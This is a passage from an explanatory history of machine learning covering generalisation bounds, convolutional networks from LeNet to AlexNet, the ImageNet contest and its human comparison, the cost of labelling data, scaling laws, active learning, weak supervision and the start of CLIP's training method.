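These networks can evidently represent almost any labelling of their training pictures, so the size of their hypothesis class cannot explain why they do well with true labels. If each of the 1.65 million weights takes 32 bits, the class contains up to 2 to the power of 53 million rules. The formula for a perfect rule would then require about 370 million examples for an error of 10 per cent. The VC dimension does not help either, because a class that can produce every labelling of 50,000 pictures has a VC dimension of at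 least 50,000.

Engineers usually add measures that discourage complicated rules, such as a penalty on large weights, but these did not explain the success either. Removing both that penalty and the random cropping of training pictures lowered test accuracy only from 89 to 86 per cent. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that have memorised the same random labels agree on the training pictures but differ substantially on new ones, which matches the oatmeal example.

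### Preferring simple rules

One reply is that a learner can have a very large class of rules if it prefers the simple ones. In the counting argument, every rule gets an equal share of the permitted chance of failure, δ. The shares can also be unequal, provided that someone fixes them before seeing the data. If rule h gets a share P(h), and the shares add up to no more than 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every rule satisfies

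error(h) ≤ training error(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m].

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that decades-old bounds of this kind already cover neural networks. If all the shares are equal, ln(1/P(h)) equals ln|H| and the bound depends on the class size again, a special case that *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) also describes. It is more useful to give larger shares to rules with shorter descriptions, by setting P(h) to 2^(−L) for a rule that takes L bits to write in a suitable code. The class can then include every possible program.

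Suppose a rule takes 1,000 binary digits and makes no mistakes on 50,000 training pictures. With δ = 0.01, its error is at most 8.4 per cent. If the labels are random instead, a rule that reproduces them will almost certainly need about 166,000 digits, the length needed to store 50,000 random choices among ten categories. The formula then gives a limit above 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing. This measure therefore gives different answers for true and random labels, which meets the objection by Zhang and colleagues that the older measures gave the same answer for both.

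Real networks are much larger than 1,000 digits, but many can be compressed a great deal after training. Wilson cites a bound that puts the error of a network with millions of weights below 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, with at least 95 per cent confidence. This guarantee is weaker than the result of an ordinary held-out test, but still informative.

Wilson shows the same behaviour in a much simpler model, a polynomial w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … with terms up to x¹⁵. Training minimises the misfit to the data plus a penalty on the coefficients, which is heavier for higher powers of x. If the penalty doubles with each power, a coefficient on x¹⁰ is penalised 512 times as heavily as an equal coefficient on x. The model therefore fits a line when the data lie on one, and uses higher powers only when the data require them. It matched or outperformed both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial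 at every dataset size Wilson tried.

A preference for simple rules helps only if the targets are simple too. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) offers evidence that many are. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Nobody can compute this length in general, but any successful compression sets an upper limit on it. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets well below the size that random labels would need. This rules out, with very high confidence, the equal weighting of all targets in Wolpert's theorem.

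They also tested whether the networks' bias toward simplicity extends beyond the tasks they were designed for. They arranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, as images and gave them to networks built for images. The networks still predicted well, and the simplicity bound was close to their measured error. In another test, the language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights tended to produce simple sequences.

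Counting remains useful for held-out tests, where the class contains only the finished models being compared. Goldblum and colleagues consider picking the best of 100 million models using 20,000 held-out examples. Their formula implies that, with 99 per cent probability, the winner's true error is less than 2.4 percentage points above its error on those examples (the paper prints 3.4). Trying many models on one test set therefore makes the winner's result less misleading than people might fear.

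Researchers disagree about how much of the puzzle this solves. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) concluded that there did not yet appear to be a satisfactory explanation, whereas Wilson thinks the supposed mysteries never required a new theory. Wilson has a good case that the old bounds can apply to large networks. But the bounds start from a trained network that is compressible, and they do not explain why training finds one. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem more strongly biased toward compressible rules.

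Goodman's objection still applies, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every length by no more than a fixed number of digits. That hardly matters for long programs, but it can change which of two short ones is shorter. A preference for simplicity can also select the wrong rule. If "striped crossing" and "pedestrian" both fit the training pictures, "striped crossing" may well be the simpler rule.

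### The source of the cases and the meaning of the labels

The PAC and agnostic guarantees assume that the training examples are drawn independently from one source and that future cases will come from the same source. Kearns and colleagues dropped almost every assumption about the target but still assumed independent examples. The soybean researchers picked their training cases for variety, which violated this condition, so the guarantees do not apply to their 97.6 per cent result.

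Valiant regarded the restriction to one source of examples as a normal part of learning. In his view, a learner and a teacher have to agree only on "natural" inputs, the ones that occur, and what their programs do with any others is irrelevant. He even suggested that philosophical arguments about unnatural cases may be meaningless. His view is harder to accept for a car, because conditions that never occurred where its makers collected their pictures may occur where somebody drives it.

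The guarantees also measure error against the labels. If a hospital uses spending as the label for medical need, 1.5 million patient records could bring a program within one percentage point of the best rule in its class for predicting which patients will be expensive. The theorem would still hold, but it would give no limit on the program's error in identifying which patients need care.

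## 1998 to 2015: recognising objects from labelled images

*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes how engineers usually built image recognition systems in the 1990s. They wrote a feature extractor, which reduced each picture to a short list of measurements, and a learning method then sorted the lists into categories. Only the sorting was learned from examples, as in the perceptron and the soybean program. Engineers spent most of their effort on the extractor and had to design a new one for each problem.

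LeCun and colleagues at AT&T's research laboratory wanted their system to learn the features from examples too. They used a convolutional neural network, a design that dominated image recognition by 2015.

### From pixels to scores

A convolutional network starts with the pixels, which are numbers. It slides a filter, a small grid of weights, across the picture. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the results.

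For example, both rows of a picture strip two pixels high and four wide might read 0, 0, 1, 1, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The filter is two pixels by two, and both its rows read −1, 1. At the left end it covers only black pixels, so the sum is 0. In the middle it covers a black column and a white one, and the sum is −1×0 + 1×1 − 1×0 + 1×1 = 2. At the right end all four pixels are white and the weights cancel out, so the sum is 0 again. The grid of responses, here 0, 2, 0, is called a feature map, and the 2 marks the place where dark changes to light.

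Next, the network replaces any negative response with zero. Without a step like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, with the same limits as a perceptron. Many networks then apply pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each neighbourhood, here 2. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, so that the rows read 0, 0, 0, 1, the responses become 0, 0, 2 and the pooled value is still 2.

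A layer has many filters, and those of the next layer work on its feature maps instead of on pixels, so they can respond to combinations, such as two edges that meet in a corner. LeCun and colleagues give the example of a seven, which has the end of a horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a vertical stroke lower down. The approximate arrangement of these features identifies the digit, even though their exact positions vary from one writer to another.

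The last layer computes a score for each category, and a formula called softmax turns the scores s₁, …, s_K into probabilities:

p_k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K))

Suppose a toy network has only the filter above and two categories. Its score for "pedestrian" is 0.5 times the pooled response, which equals 1, and its score for "no pedestrian" is always 0. The probability of "pedestrian" is then e/(e + 1), or about 0.731.

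### One step of training

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. A common choice is L = −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the recorded label. The loss is zero if p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. If the label on the strip is "pedestrian", the loss is −ln 0.731, or 0.313.

Gradient descent changes each weight w in the direction that reduces the loss:

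w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight, and η sets the size of the step. For a filter weight that lies over a pixel of value x, the derivative is a product of three rates:

∂L/∂w = (p − 1) × 0.5 × x

These are the rates at which the loss changes with the score, the score with the filter's response, and the response with the weight. The two right-hand weights lie over white pixels, so the product for each is −0.269 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.134. If η is 1, each rises from 1 to 1.134. The left-hand weights lie over black pixels and stay the same. The filter's response to the strip rises from 2 to 2.27, the probability of "pedestrian" rises to 0.757, and the loss falls to 0.279. In a real network, the 0.5 would change in the same step.

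This closely resembles Rosenblatt's rule for the perceptron, which added (u − y)x to each weight. The main difference is the factor of 0.5, which passes part of the correction back to an earlier layer. Rosenblatt's machine could not pass corrections back because its answer jumped from 0 to 1, so a small change in a weight usually left the answer unchanged. Multiplying the rates layer by layer, from the output back to the input, is called backpropagation. Researchers had worried that gradient descent would get stuck at settings that no small change could improve. LeCun and colleagues report that this rarely mattered in practice, and call the reason "somewhat of a theoretical mystery".

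### The parts that people specify

People still choose the architecture (the number, size and arrangement of the filters), the loss, the categories and the examples. Training finds the weights, and therefore the features. The loss is a formal specification, since a machine can compute it, but it specifies agreement with the labels and doesn't define what a pedestrian is.

The architecture contains a good deal of human knowledge about pictures. A filter uses the same weights at every position because, as LeCun and colleagues argue, a detector that is useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful everywhere. Sharing weights also greatly reduces their number. The first layer of LeNet-5, their main network, has six filters of 5 by 5 pixels, each with one added constant, which makes 156 adjustable numbers. The layer would need about 4.8 million if each of its 4,704 units had its own weight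 for each of the 1,024 input pixels.

Sharing filters is an inductive bias that suits images because an object remains the same object when it moves across the picture. Using small filters builds in a second assumption, that neighbouring pixels are related. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives every pixel, has neither assumption built in. Shuffling the pixels of every picture in the same way would not affect how well it learns, but would remove most of a convolutional network's advantage. Sharing filters can be unhelpful when position determines the answer, as on a form where a tick in the left-hand box means "yes" and one in the right-hand box means "no".

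### LeNet and handwritten digits

LeCun and colleagues tested their networks on handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection they assembled from two existing ones. Employees of the US Census Bureau had written one set and high-school students the other. The employees' digits were much easier to read, so a program trained on one set and tested on the other would have faced a different kind of input. The theory of learning assumes that all cases come from a single source, and mixing the two sets brought the data closer to that. MNIST has 60,000 digits for training, and the team tested on 10,000 others. No student's digits appeared in both the training set and the test set.

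| Method | Adjustable numbers | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| One weighted sum of the pixels per digit | 7,850 | 12% |
| Fully connected network, 300 hidden units | about 240,000 | 4.7% |
| LeNet-1, a small convolutional network | about 2,600 | 1.7% |
| LeNet-5 | about 60,000 | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5, with distorted copies added to the training set | about 60,000 | 0.8% |

LeNet-1 had about a ninetieth as many adjustable numbers as the fully connected network but made fewer than half as many errors, so its architecture must have contributed a lot. The results did not establish that networks were the best method, because a version of the support vector machine, a rival technique, also reached an error rate of 0.8 per cent. It needed far more computation, however.

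The best LeNet-5 misread 82 digits. Some were ambiguous, but people could easily read several others, written in styles that were rare in the training set. LeCun and colleagues expected more training data to help with those. Banks were already using a system built around LeNet-5 to read millions of cheques.

### AlexNet and the 2012 contest

Everyday objects in photographs are much harder to recognise than digits, which fill the frame and belong to only ten categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual contest that became the standard test. Its organisers gave teams more than a million web photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, and online workers had checked the labels. A program could make five guesses per picture, and its top-5 error was the share of pictures for which none of the five matched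 the label.

The winners in 2010 and 2011 relied on features designed by hand. The 2010 team used one called SIFT, which records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction around a point. A learning method then sorted pictures using a summary of many such measurements.

| Year | Winner | Features | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | designed by hand | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | designed by hand | 25.8% |
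| 2012 | AlexNet | learned | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | learned | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | learned | 6.7% |

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), at the University of Toronto, introduced AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had an error of 16.4 per cent, or 15.3 per cent when also trained on pictures from outside the contest. The runner-up in 2012 used hand-designed features and had an error of 26.2 per cent. Almost every team in 2013 used convolutional networks.

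AlexNet had five convolutional layers and 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5. Its filters began as random noise, and the team trained it for about a week on two graphics processors. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that so large a network "overfits a lot", which means that it fits the training pictures much better than new ones. They used two main remedies:

- **Altered copies.** The program cut a random patch of 224 by 224 pixels from each picture of 256 by 256, and sometimes used its mirror image.
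- **Dropout.** At each training step the program switched off a random half of the units in two of the last layers, so that no unit could depend too heavily on another.

By giving the altered copies the same labels as the originals, the team explicitly specified a small part of the task, namely that a dog is still a dog when it faces the other way or stands slightly further to the left. Mirroring can change the correct label in some other tasks, such as reading letters, where the mirror image of "b" is "d".

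All the teams could use the same training pictures, so the amount of data cannot explain AlexNet's lead over the runner-up. AlexNet's architecture was similar to that of LeNet, from 1998, so it cannot fully explain the lead either. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) attributes the revival of these networks to larger training sets, fast graphics processors and better methods of preventing overfitting, such as dropout.

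### What the layers learned

Zeiler and Fergus trained a network much like AlexNet and examined the features it had learned. For each feature map in a random sample, they collected the nine strongest responses to pictures not used in training and traced each response back to the pixels that caused it. Maps in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Maps in the third layer responded to textures, such as mesh, and to printed text. The fourth layer had maps for dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth had maps for whole objects, such as keyboards, in varied positions.

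Each label named only the main object in a picture, not features such as a dog's face. The network learned such intermediate features because they reduced the loss. Zeiler and Fergus kept these features, retrained only the last layer on two older collections of photographs, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, and beat the best published results on both. Previously, engineers had to redesign their feature extractor for each new problem.

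Zeiler and Fergus also covered parts of a picture with a grey square to find out which parts affected the network's answer. The network labelled a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and not the ball. For a picture of a car, covering the wheel had the greatest effect. These tests suggest that the network was using the object and not just its surroundings, but the paper shows only three such pictures. One map in the fifth layer responded to grass in the background, whatever stood in front of it.

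### People against GoogLeNet

By 2014 the winning error was so low that Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford University, where the contest's organisers worked, set out to measure how well people would do. Karpathy (2014) explains in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* that a person would not score 100 per cent, because the workers who checked the labels had answered questions such as "Is this a Border Terrier or not?", an easier task than choosing among 1,000 categories.

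Karpathy built a web page that showed a test picture beside the list of categories, with 13 example pictures for each category. His colleagues kept overlooking categories and got 13 to 15 per cent wrong, so Karpathy did most of the work alone. He practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 at about one a minute. His top-5 error was 5.1 per cent, compared with 6.8 per cent for GoogLeNet on the same pictures. A second person practised on 100 pictures, then labelled 258 and got 12.0 per cent wrong, compared with 5.8 per cent for GoogLeNet on the same 258.

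The figure of 5.1 per cent, often quoted as "human-level performance", comes from one person, Karpathy. Russakovsky and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce a lead over the network as large as his only about 2 per cent of the time. That calculation accounts for which pictures were chosen but not for which person was tested, and the other person tested did worse than the network.

The 1,500 pictures are more informative about the kinds of mistake. Karpathy made 76 errors and GoogLeNet 102, but they were both wrong on only 30 pictures. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute most of the errors to these causes:

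| Cause of the error | Karpathy | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Overlooking a category on the list | 18 | not applicable |
| Several objects in the picture | 12 | 24 |
| Too few example pictures on the page | 4 | not applicable |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter that changed the colours or contrast | 0 | 13 |
| Painting, toy, statue or other likeness | 0 | 6 |

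Karpathy and GoogLeNet had similar error rates but quite different abilities. Many of Karpathy's errors came from gaps in specialist knowledge, since the list of categories includes about 120 breeds of dog. GoogLeNet often failed at tasks people find easy, such as recognising a quill in someone's hand from a few visible feathers.

In February 2015 *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a network with an error of 4.94 per cent, the first published result below 5.1. It added that this did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general. Even on this test the lead was doubtful, because the usual margin of error on 1,500 pictures is about 1.1 percentage points. In 2020 *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* tested five people on labels that allowed more than one right answer per picture. All five beat the early-2015 networks by 3 to 9 per cent, and the best of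 them was about level with the best network of 2020.

### The dataset as source code

Some researchers argued for relying on large amounts of data before AlexNet. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Halevy, Norvig and Pereira of Google told their colleagues to "stop acting as if our goal is to author extremely elegant theories" and wrote that a simple model with plenty of data does better than a complicated one with less. One of their examples was a program that fills a gap in a photograph with pieces of other photographs. It worked poorly with thousands of photographs to draw on and quite well with millions. They argued that people care about only a finite number of distinctions, so a billion or so examples can come close to covering a task.

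ImageNet supports only part of this argument. Halevy and colleagues wrote mainly about language, and recommended existing data, such as translated documents, because annotation by hand was slow, expensive and hard for experts to agree on. ImageNet succeeded with labels that people checked by hand, and AlexNet was not a simple model.

Karpathy took the idea further in a 2017 essay, *Software 2.0*, when he was working at the carmaker Tesla. In ordinary software, which he called Software 1.0, a programmer writes instructions and a compiler translates them into a runnable program. In Software 2.0, the source code consists of "the dataset that defines the desirable behavior" and an architecture that provides a "rough skeleton". Training "compiles the dataset into the binary", meaning the finished network. The people who label data become programmers, who correct failures by adding labelled examples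 of the hard cases. Karpathy expected this approach to spread wherever a program is hard to write but its results are easy to test repeatedly.

The essay describes well how engineers now work on tasks such as recognising pedestrians. Its comparison of datasets with source code is weaker, because source code normally determines what a program does with every input, whereas a dataset specifies only part of that behaviour. Karpathy admitted related problems, including that it is very hard to tell how a large network works and that a network can "silently fail" by adopting biases in its training data.

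Other researchers doubted that more data would be enough. In *Challenging Images For Minds and Machines*, Rosenfeld and Tsotsos (2018) noted that some people considered machine vision "as good as solved". They cited an experiment in which enlarging the training set from 10 million to 300 million pictures raised a score for locating objects only from 53 to 58 per cent. They argued that, at that rate, further gains would soon become impractical even for the richest laboratories.

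### Image recognition in 2026

By 2016 the winning top-5 error had fallen to about 3 per cent, according to *Where have we been?*, a talk by Li and Deng, two of ImageNet's creators. The contest ended in 2017, but researchers still use the collection, usually with the stricter top-1 measure, which allows only one guess. They also test multimodal language models on it. These models take both text and pictures as input, so a user can ask about an object in ordinary words, and the designer need not fix a list of categories in advance.

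Wrong labels now account for much of the remaining error. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, checked the 50,000 ImageNet pictures that researchers normally use for testing and found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong. Correcting them raised the measured accuracy of networks trained on labelled pictures by up to 1.2 per cent, and that of multimodal models by 5 to 6 per cent. The difference may arise because networks trained on ImageNet had learned some of the patterns in its labelling, while multimodal models had given correct answers that were marked wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet-Hard, a collection that earlier models got wrong, have a wrong label, although much of that estimate depends on a single annotator.

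## 2007 to 2026: what the examples cost

AlexNet learned from more than a million photographs, and people had to check the labels. The cost of such work is roughly a product, plus some overheads:

cost = items × labels per item × time per label × wage + overheads

Suppose three workers each spend two seconds on each of a million pictures and earn $6 an hour. Together they work 6 million seconds, or about 1,670 hours, which costs $10,000. That excludes overheads such as finding candidate pictures, writing instructions, checking the work and redoing whatever fails the check.

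A task that is hard to specify raises several of these factors at once. Almost anyone can quickly tell whether a picture shows a cat, but deciding whether it shows a Burmese cat takes longer, and the builders need more opinions before they can trust the answer.

### The first plan for ImageNet

ImageNet's creators wanted pictures for the categories in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Li, in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things* (2010), gives the arithmetic of the original plan. It had 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate pictures each, and needed two to five people to check each picture. With three people, each judging two pictures a second, the work would take

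40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600,000,000 seconds,

or about 19 years without a break. A later version of the slide, by Li and Deng, prints an extra zero in the total, but 19 years matches 600 million seconds.

The total is about 167,000 hours. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) gives $3.85 an hour as the median of national minimum wages, and at that rate the work would cost about $640,000. The paper also cites annotation rates from around $1 to $50 an hour, which would put the cost between $170,000 and $8.3 million.

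Li concluded that no graduate student would want to do the project. Sharing the work among 1,000 people would reduce the time from 19 years to a week of round-the-clock work, but the number of hours to pay for would stay the same. The estimate also optimistically assumed half a second per picture. At two seconds, the bill would be four times as large.

### How crowd workers built it

In the summer of 2008 the team discovered crowdsourcing, which splits a job into small tasks for many people online. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can post such tasks and pay people to do them. ImageNet had 3 million pictures by December 2008 and 11 million by April 2010. Li and Deng count 49,000 workers from 167 countries.

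Deng, Dong and colleagues describe in *ImageNet* (2009) how they collected pictures for each category. A program sent WordNet's synonyms for the category to several image search engines. The engines returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the team also ran queries with a broader term added, such as "whippet dog" for "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidates per category on average. Workers then saw a set of candidates with the category's definition and selected the pictures that contained the object.

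Most candidate pictures were wrong. Li reports that, for mammals, an average of 26 per cent were right, but the share ranged from 80 per cent for bottlenose dolphins to 1 per cent for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar. If each candidate gets k checks and a share q of the candidates is usable, finding each usable picture takes k/q checks. With three checks per candidate, a usable picture takes about 4 checks for a dolphin and 300 for a fanaloka.

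The number of checks also varied. For each category, the team first collected at least ten votes on every picture in a sample and used them to estimate how reliable the votes were. Two "yes" votes with none against meant a 97 per cent chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83 per cent chance that it showed a Burmese cat. A third "yes" raised the Burmese figure to 90 per cent. Workers then voted on each remaining picture until its estimated chance of belonging to the category passed a set threshold.

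The instructions also needed work. One of WordNet's meanings of "keyboard" is a board with hooks for hanging keys. Some workers clicked on pictures without reading the definition, so the team added a quiz on it.

Independent checkers examined 80 categories and found that 99.7 per cent of the pictures were correctly labelled. This is hard to reconcile with the 12 per cent of wrong labels that Volkov and colleagues found in ImageNet's test pictures in 2026. Part of the difference probably comes from the question workers were asked. A worker asked only whether a picture contains a desk can truthfully answer "yes" when the main object is a computer.

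### Outlines and eye disease

Some tasks need training pictures labeled with more than an object's name. A car's software has to know where a pedestrian is, so its training pictures may need a box or an exact outline around each person. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) presents outlines of 2.5 million objects in 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes.

Workers spent about 20,000 hours marking which categories each picture contained, then another 10,000 marking every object in those categories. Eight people did each step for every picture, because one person easily overlooks a small object. Even if each had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing it, the chance that all eight would miss it is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4 per cent.

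Drawing 1,000 outlines took over 22 hours, or about 79 seconds each, so 2.5 million would take 55,000 hours. The three stages add up to about 85,000 hours, although Lin and colleagues report a total of "over 70,000". At $3.85 an hour, 85,000 hours would cost about $330,000.

To save money, Lin and colleagues had only one worker draw each outline, and relied on training and checks to keep the outlines accurate. Only about a third of workers passed the training task. Three to five other workers then judged each outline. Each batch they judged included four outlines known to be bad, and they had to spot at least three. Rejected objects went back into the queue. The team also left some categories, including windows, doors and street signs, out of the first release because they were too ambiguous. This saved labelling time but left the dataset without labels for those categories.

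*Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) estimates that drawing a box around an object takes 7 seconds, compared with 79 for tracing its outline. Finding and naming the object takes another 43 seconds in either case, so using a box reduces the total only from 122 seconds to 50.

Medical labels need expensive annotators. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) trained a network to find an eye disease in photographs of the retina. A panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded each of the 128,175 training photographs three to seven times, giving at least 384,000 grades. Assuming each grade took a minute and the doctors earned $100 an hour, the grading would have cost about $640,000, as much as ImageNet's plan to check 400 million pictures at the minimum wage.

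On one test set, at a setting chosen to avoid false alarms, the network caught 90.3 per cent of the cases that needed a referral and cleared 98.1 per cent of the others. Its performance stopped improving at about 60,000 training photographs, so more than half of the grading may have added little.

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2018) put more work into each label instead, in *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards*. Three retinal specialists graded photographs separately and then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. This is slow, so the team did it for only 3,737 of the development photographs, about 0.2 per cent, which it used to tune a network trained on ordinary grades. The discussions often revealed tiny bulges in blood vessels that a majority of graders had missed.

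The network's score for detecting moderate or worse disease rose from 0.934 to 0.986. The score is the chance that the network ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. The team switched to sharper pictures at the same time, so better labels cannot account for the whole increase. Still, a few thousand careful labels cost little compared with 1.6 million ordinary ones, and they also make the test more reliable.

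### Why the last errors cost the most

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how quickly errors fall as a training set grows. They trained networks on larger and larger portions of the same data, in image recognition, speech recognition, translation and text prediction. In each field, over a wide range of sizes, the error followed a power law:

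error ≈ αm^(−b) + γ

Here m is the number of examples, α sets the overall level of the error, b measures how fast the error falls, and γ is a floor that more examples cannot lower. Ignoring γ, halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as many examples, or about ten times as many when b = 0.3.

| Task or theory | b | Examples needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| PAC formula, when some rule is perfect | 1 | 2 times |
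| Agnostic formula, for the gap to the best rule | 0.5 | 4 times |
| ImageNet, five guesses | 0.488 | 4 times |
| ImageNet, one guess | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10 times |
| German-to-English translation (projected) | 0.128 | 225 times |

Suppose a network makes errors on 20 per cent of cases after training on a million examples, and b is 0.3. Reaching 10 per cent takes about 10 million examples, and 5 per cent takes about 100 million. The first improvement requires 0.9 million new labels per percentage point and the second requires 18 million, so if every label has the same price, each percentage point costs twenty times as much in the second.

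Spending on better models can save a lot of labelling. Hestness and colleagues found that better architectures lowered the whole curve but left b unchanged. At b = 0.3, a design that halves the error therefore helps as much as collecting ten times the data. But with fewer than about 25 pictures per ImageNet category, the networks did little better than guess.

These curves are useful for planning but risky to extend far. *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023) lists several later studies that also found power laws in vision and language. It also lists others that needed more flexible curves to predict how much data a task would take.

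The floor matters most when the error is already close to it. If the floor is 4 per cent and the error is 6 per cent, ten times as much data would only halve the 2 points above the floor, leaving an error of 5 per cent. Hestness and colleagues say wrong labels are one cause of the floor, so correcting them, as Krause and colleagues did for part of their data, could reduce the error and cost far less.

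### Rare cases

An average error rate can hide failures on rare cases. If wheelchair users appear in one street picture in 10,000 and a network misses all of them, its overall error rises by only 0.01 percentage points. Collecting 1,000 pictures of wheelchair users by random sampling would mean looking through about 10 million pictures. At half a second each, that would take almost 1,400 hours, not counting the time needed to draw outlines.

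Testing for rare events is expensive for the same reason. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car's true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of driving m miles without a death is about e^(−rm). For the test to give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than the human one, this chance must be 5 per cent when r is the human rate:

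m = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles, and that distance would be enough only if nobody died. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles. A fleet of 2,500 cars could cover 275 million miles in six months, but a change to the software may alter the death rate, which would make the old miles weaker evidence about the new version.

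Builders therefore search for rare cases, stage them or simulate them. This costs much less than waiting for them to happen, but somebody has to think of each case first. The resulting collection also doesn't reflect how often these cases occur, so an error rate measured on it can't be taken as the error rate on the road.

### Labelling fewer examples

In active learning, a program chooses which examples people should label. Suppose 1,000 patients are lined up by the result of a blood test, and everyone above some unknown point has a disease. A doctor who labelled patients at random might have to examine hundreds to find the point precisely. A program could instead pick the middle patient for the doctor to examine, set aside the half whose labels the diagnosis settles, and repeat with the rest. Ten labels would be enough, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

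Real tasks rarely have such a tidy order, and one wrong answer would send this search to the wrong half. A common method for networks is to have people label the examples on which the current network is least certain. This can reduce the number of labels needed, but it doesn't select examples that the network gets wrong with high confidence, such as shop-window mannequins that it classifies as pedestrians.

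Active learning also gives up the random sample that learning theory's guarantees depend on, so builders still have to label a separate random sample for testing. The chosen examples may also suit only the model that chose them. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2019) tested this on language tasks in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* and found that examples chosen by one model often helped a different model no more than random examples did. This is a serious drawback when a dataset is meant to outlast several generations of models.

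### Written rules as annotators

Weak supervision brings back handwritten rules, but only as a source of imperfect labels. In *Snorkel* (2017), Ratner, Bach and colleagues had experts write short programs that label an example or abstain. A rule for medical reports might label any report containing the word "fracture" as abnormal, and would mislabel one that says "no fracture seen". A network then learns from the combined labels of many such rules, and may pick up evidence that none of the rules uses.

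The surprising part is that the system can estimate how accurate the rules are without knowing any right answers. Take three rules that always vote. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be their accuracies, and let c = 2a − 1 for each, so that c is 0 for a rule that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. If the rules make their mistakes independently, and are equally accurate on both kinds of report, the share of reports on which rules 1 and 2 agree, g₁₂, satisfies

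2g₁₂ − 1 = c₁c₂,

and the same holds for the other pairs. Suppose rules 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of reports, rules 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and rules 2 and 3 on 62 per cent. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. It follows that c₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64, so c₁ is 0.8 and rule 1 is right 90 per cent of the time, assuming it does better than guessing. The other two come out at 80 and 70 per cent. Snorkel uses a more general statistical model based on the same idea.

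In a user study, experts built models 2.8 times faster this way, and the models scored 45.5 per cent higher on average than ones trained on seven hours of hand labels. But with this method, nobody judges each case individually. The calculation also depends on the rules making independent mistakes. If two rules both mislabel "no fracture seen", their agreement makes both look more accurate than they are. Experts can also write rules for text much more easily than for images, so the method helps least with tasks that nobody can put into words.

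### Captions from the web

Many pictures on the web already have descriptions that somebody wrote for another purpose. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI used such pictures and their descriptions to train CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million pairs by searching for 500,000 words and phrases, with at most 20,000 pairs for each.

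CLIP has two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Training takes a batch of N pairs and computes a similarity score sᵢⱼ between every picture i and every text j. The loss for picture i is

Lᵢ = −ln [e^(sᵢᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ₁) + … + e^(sᵢN))].

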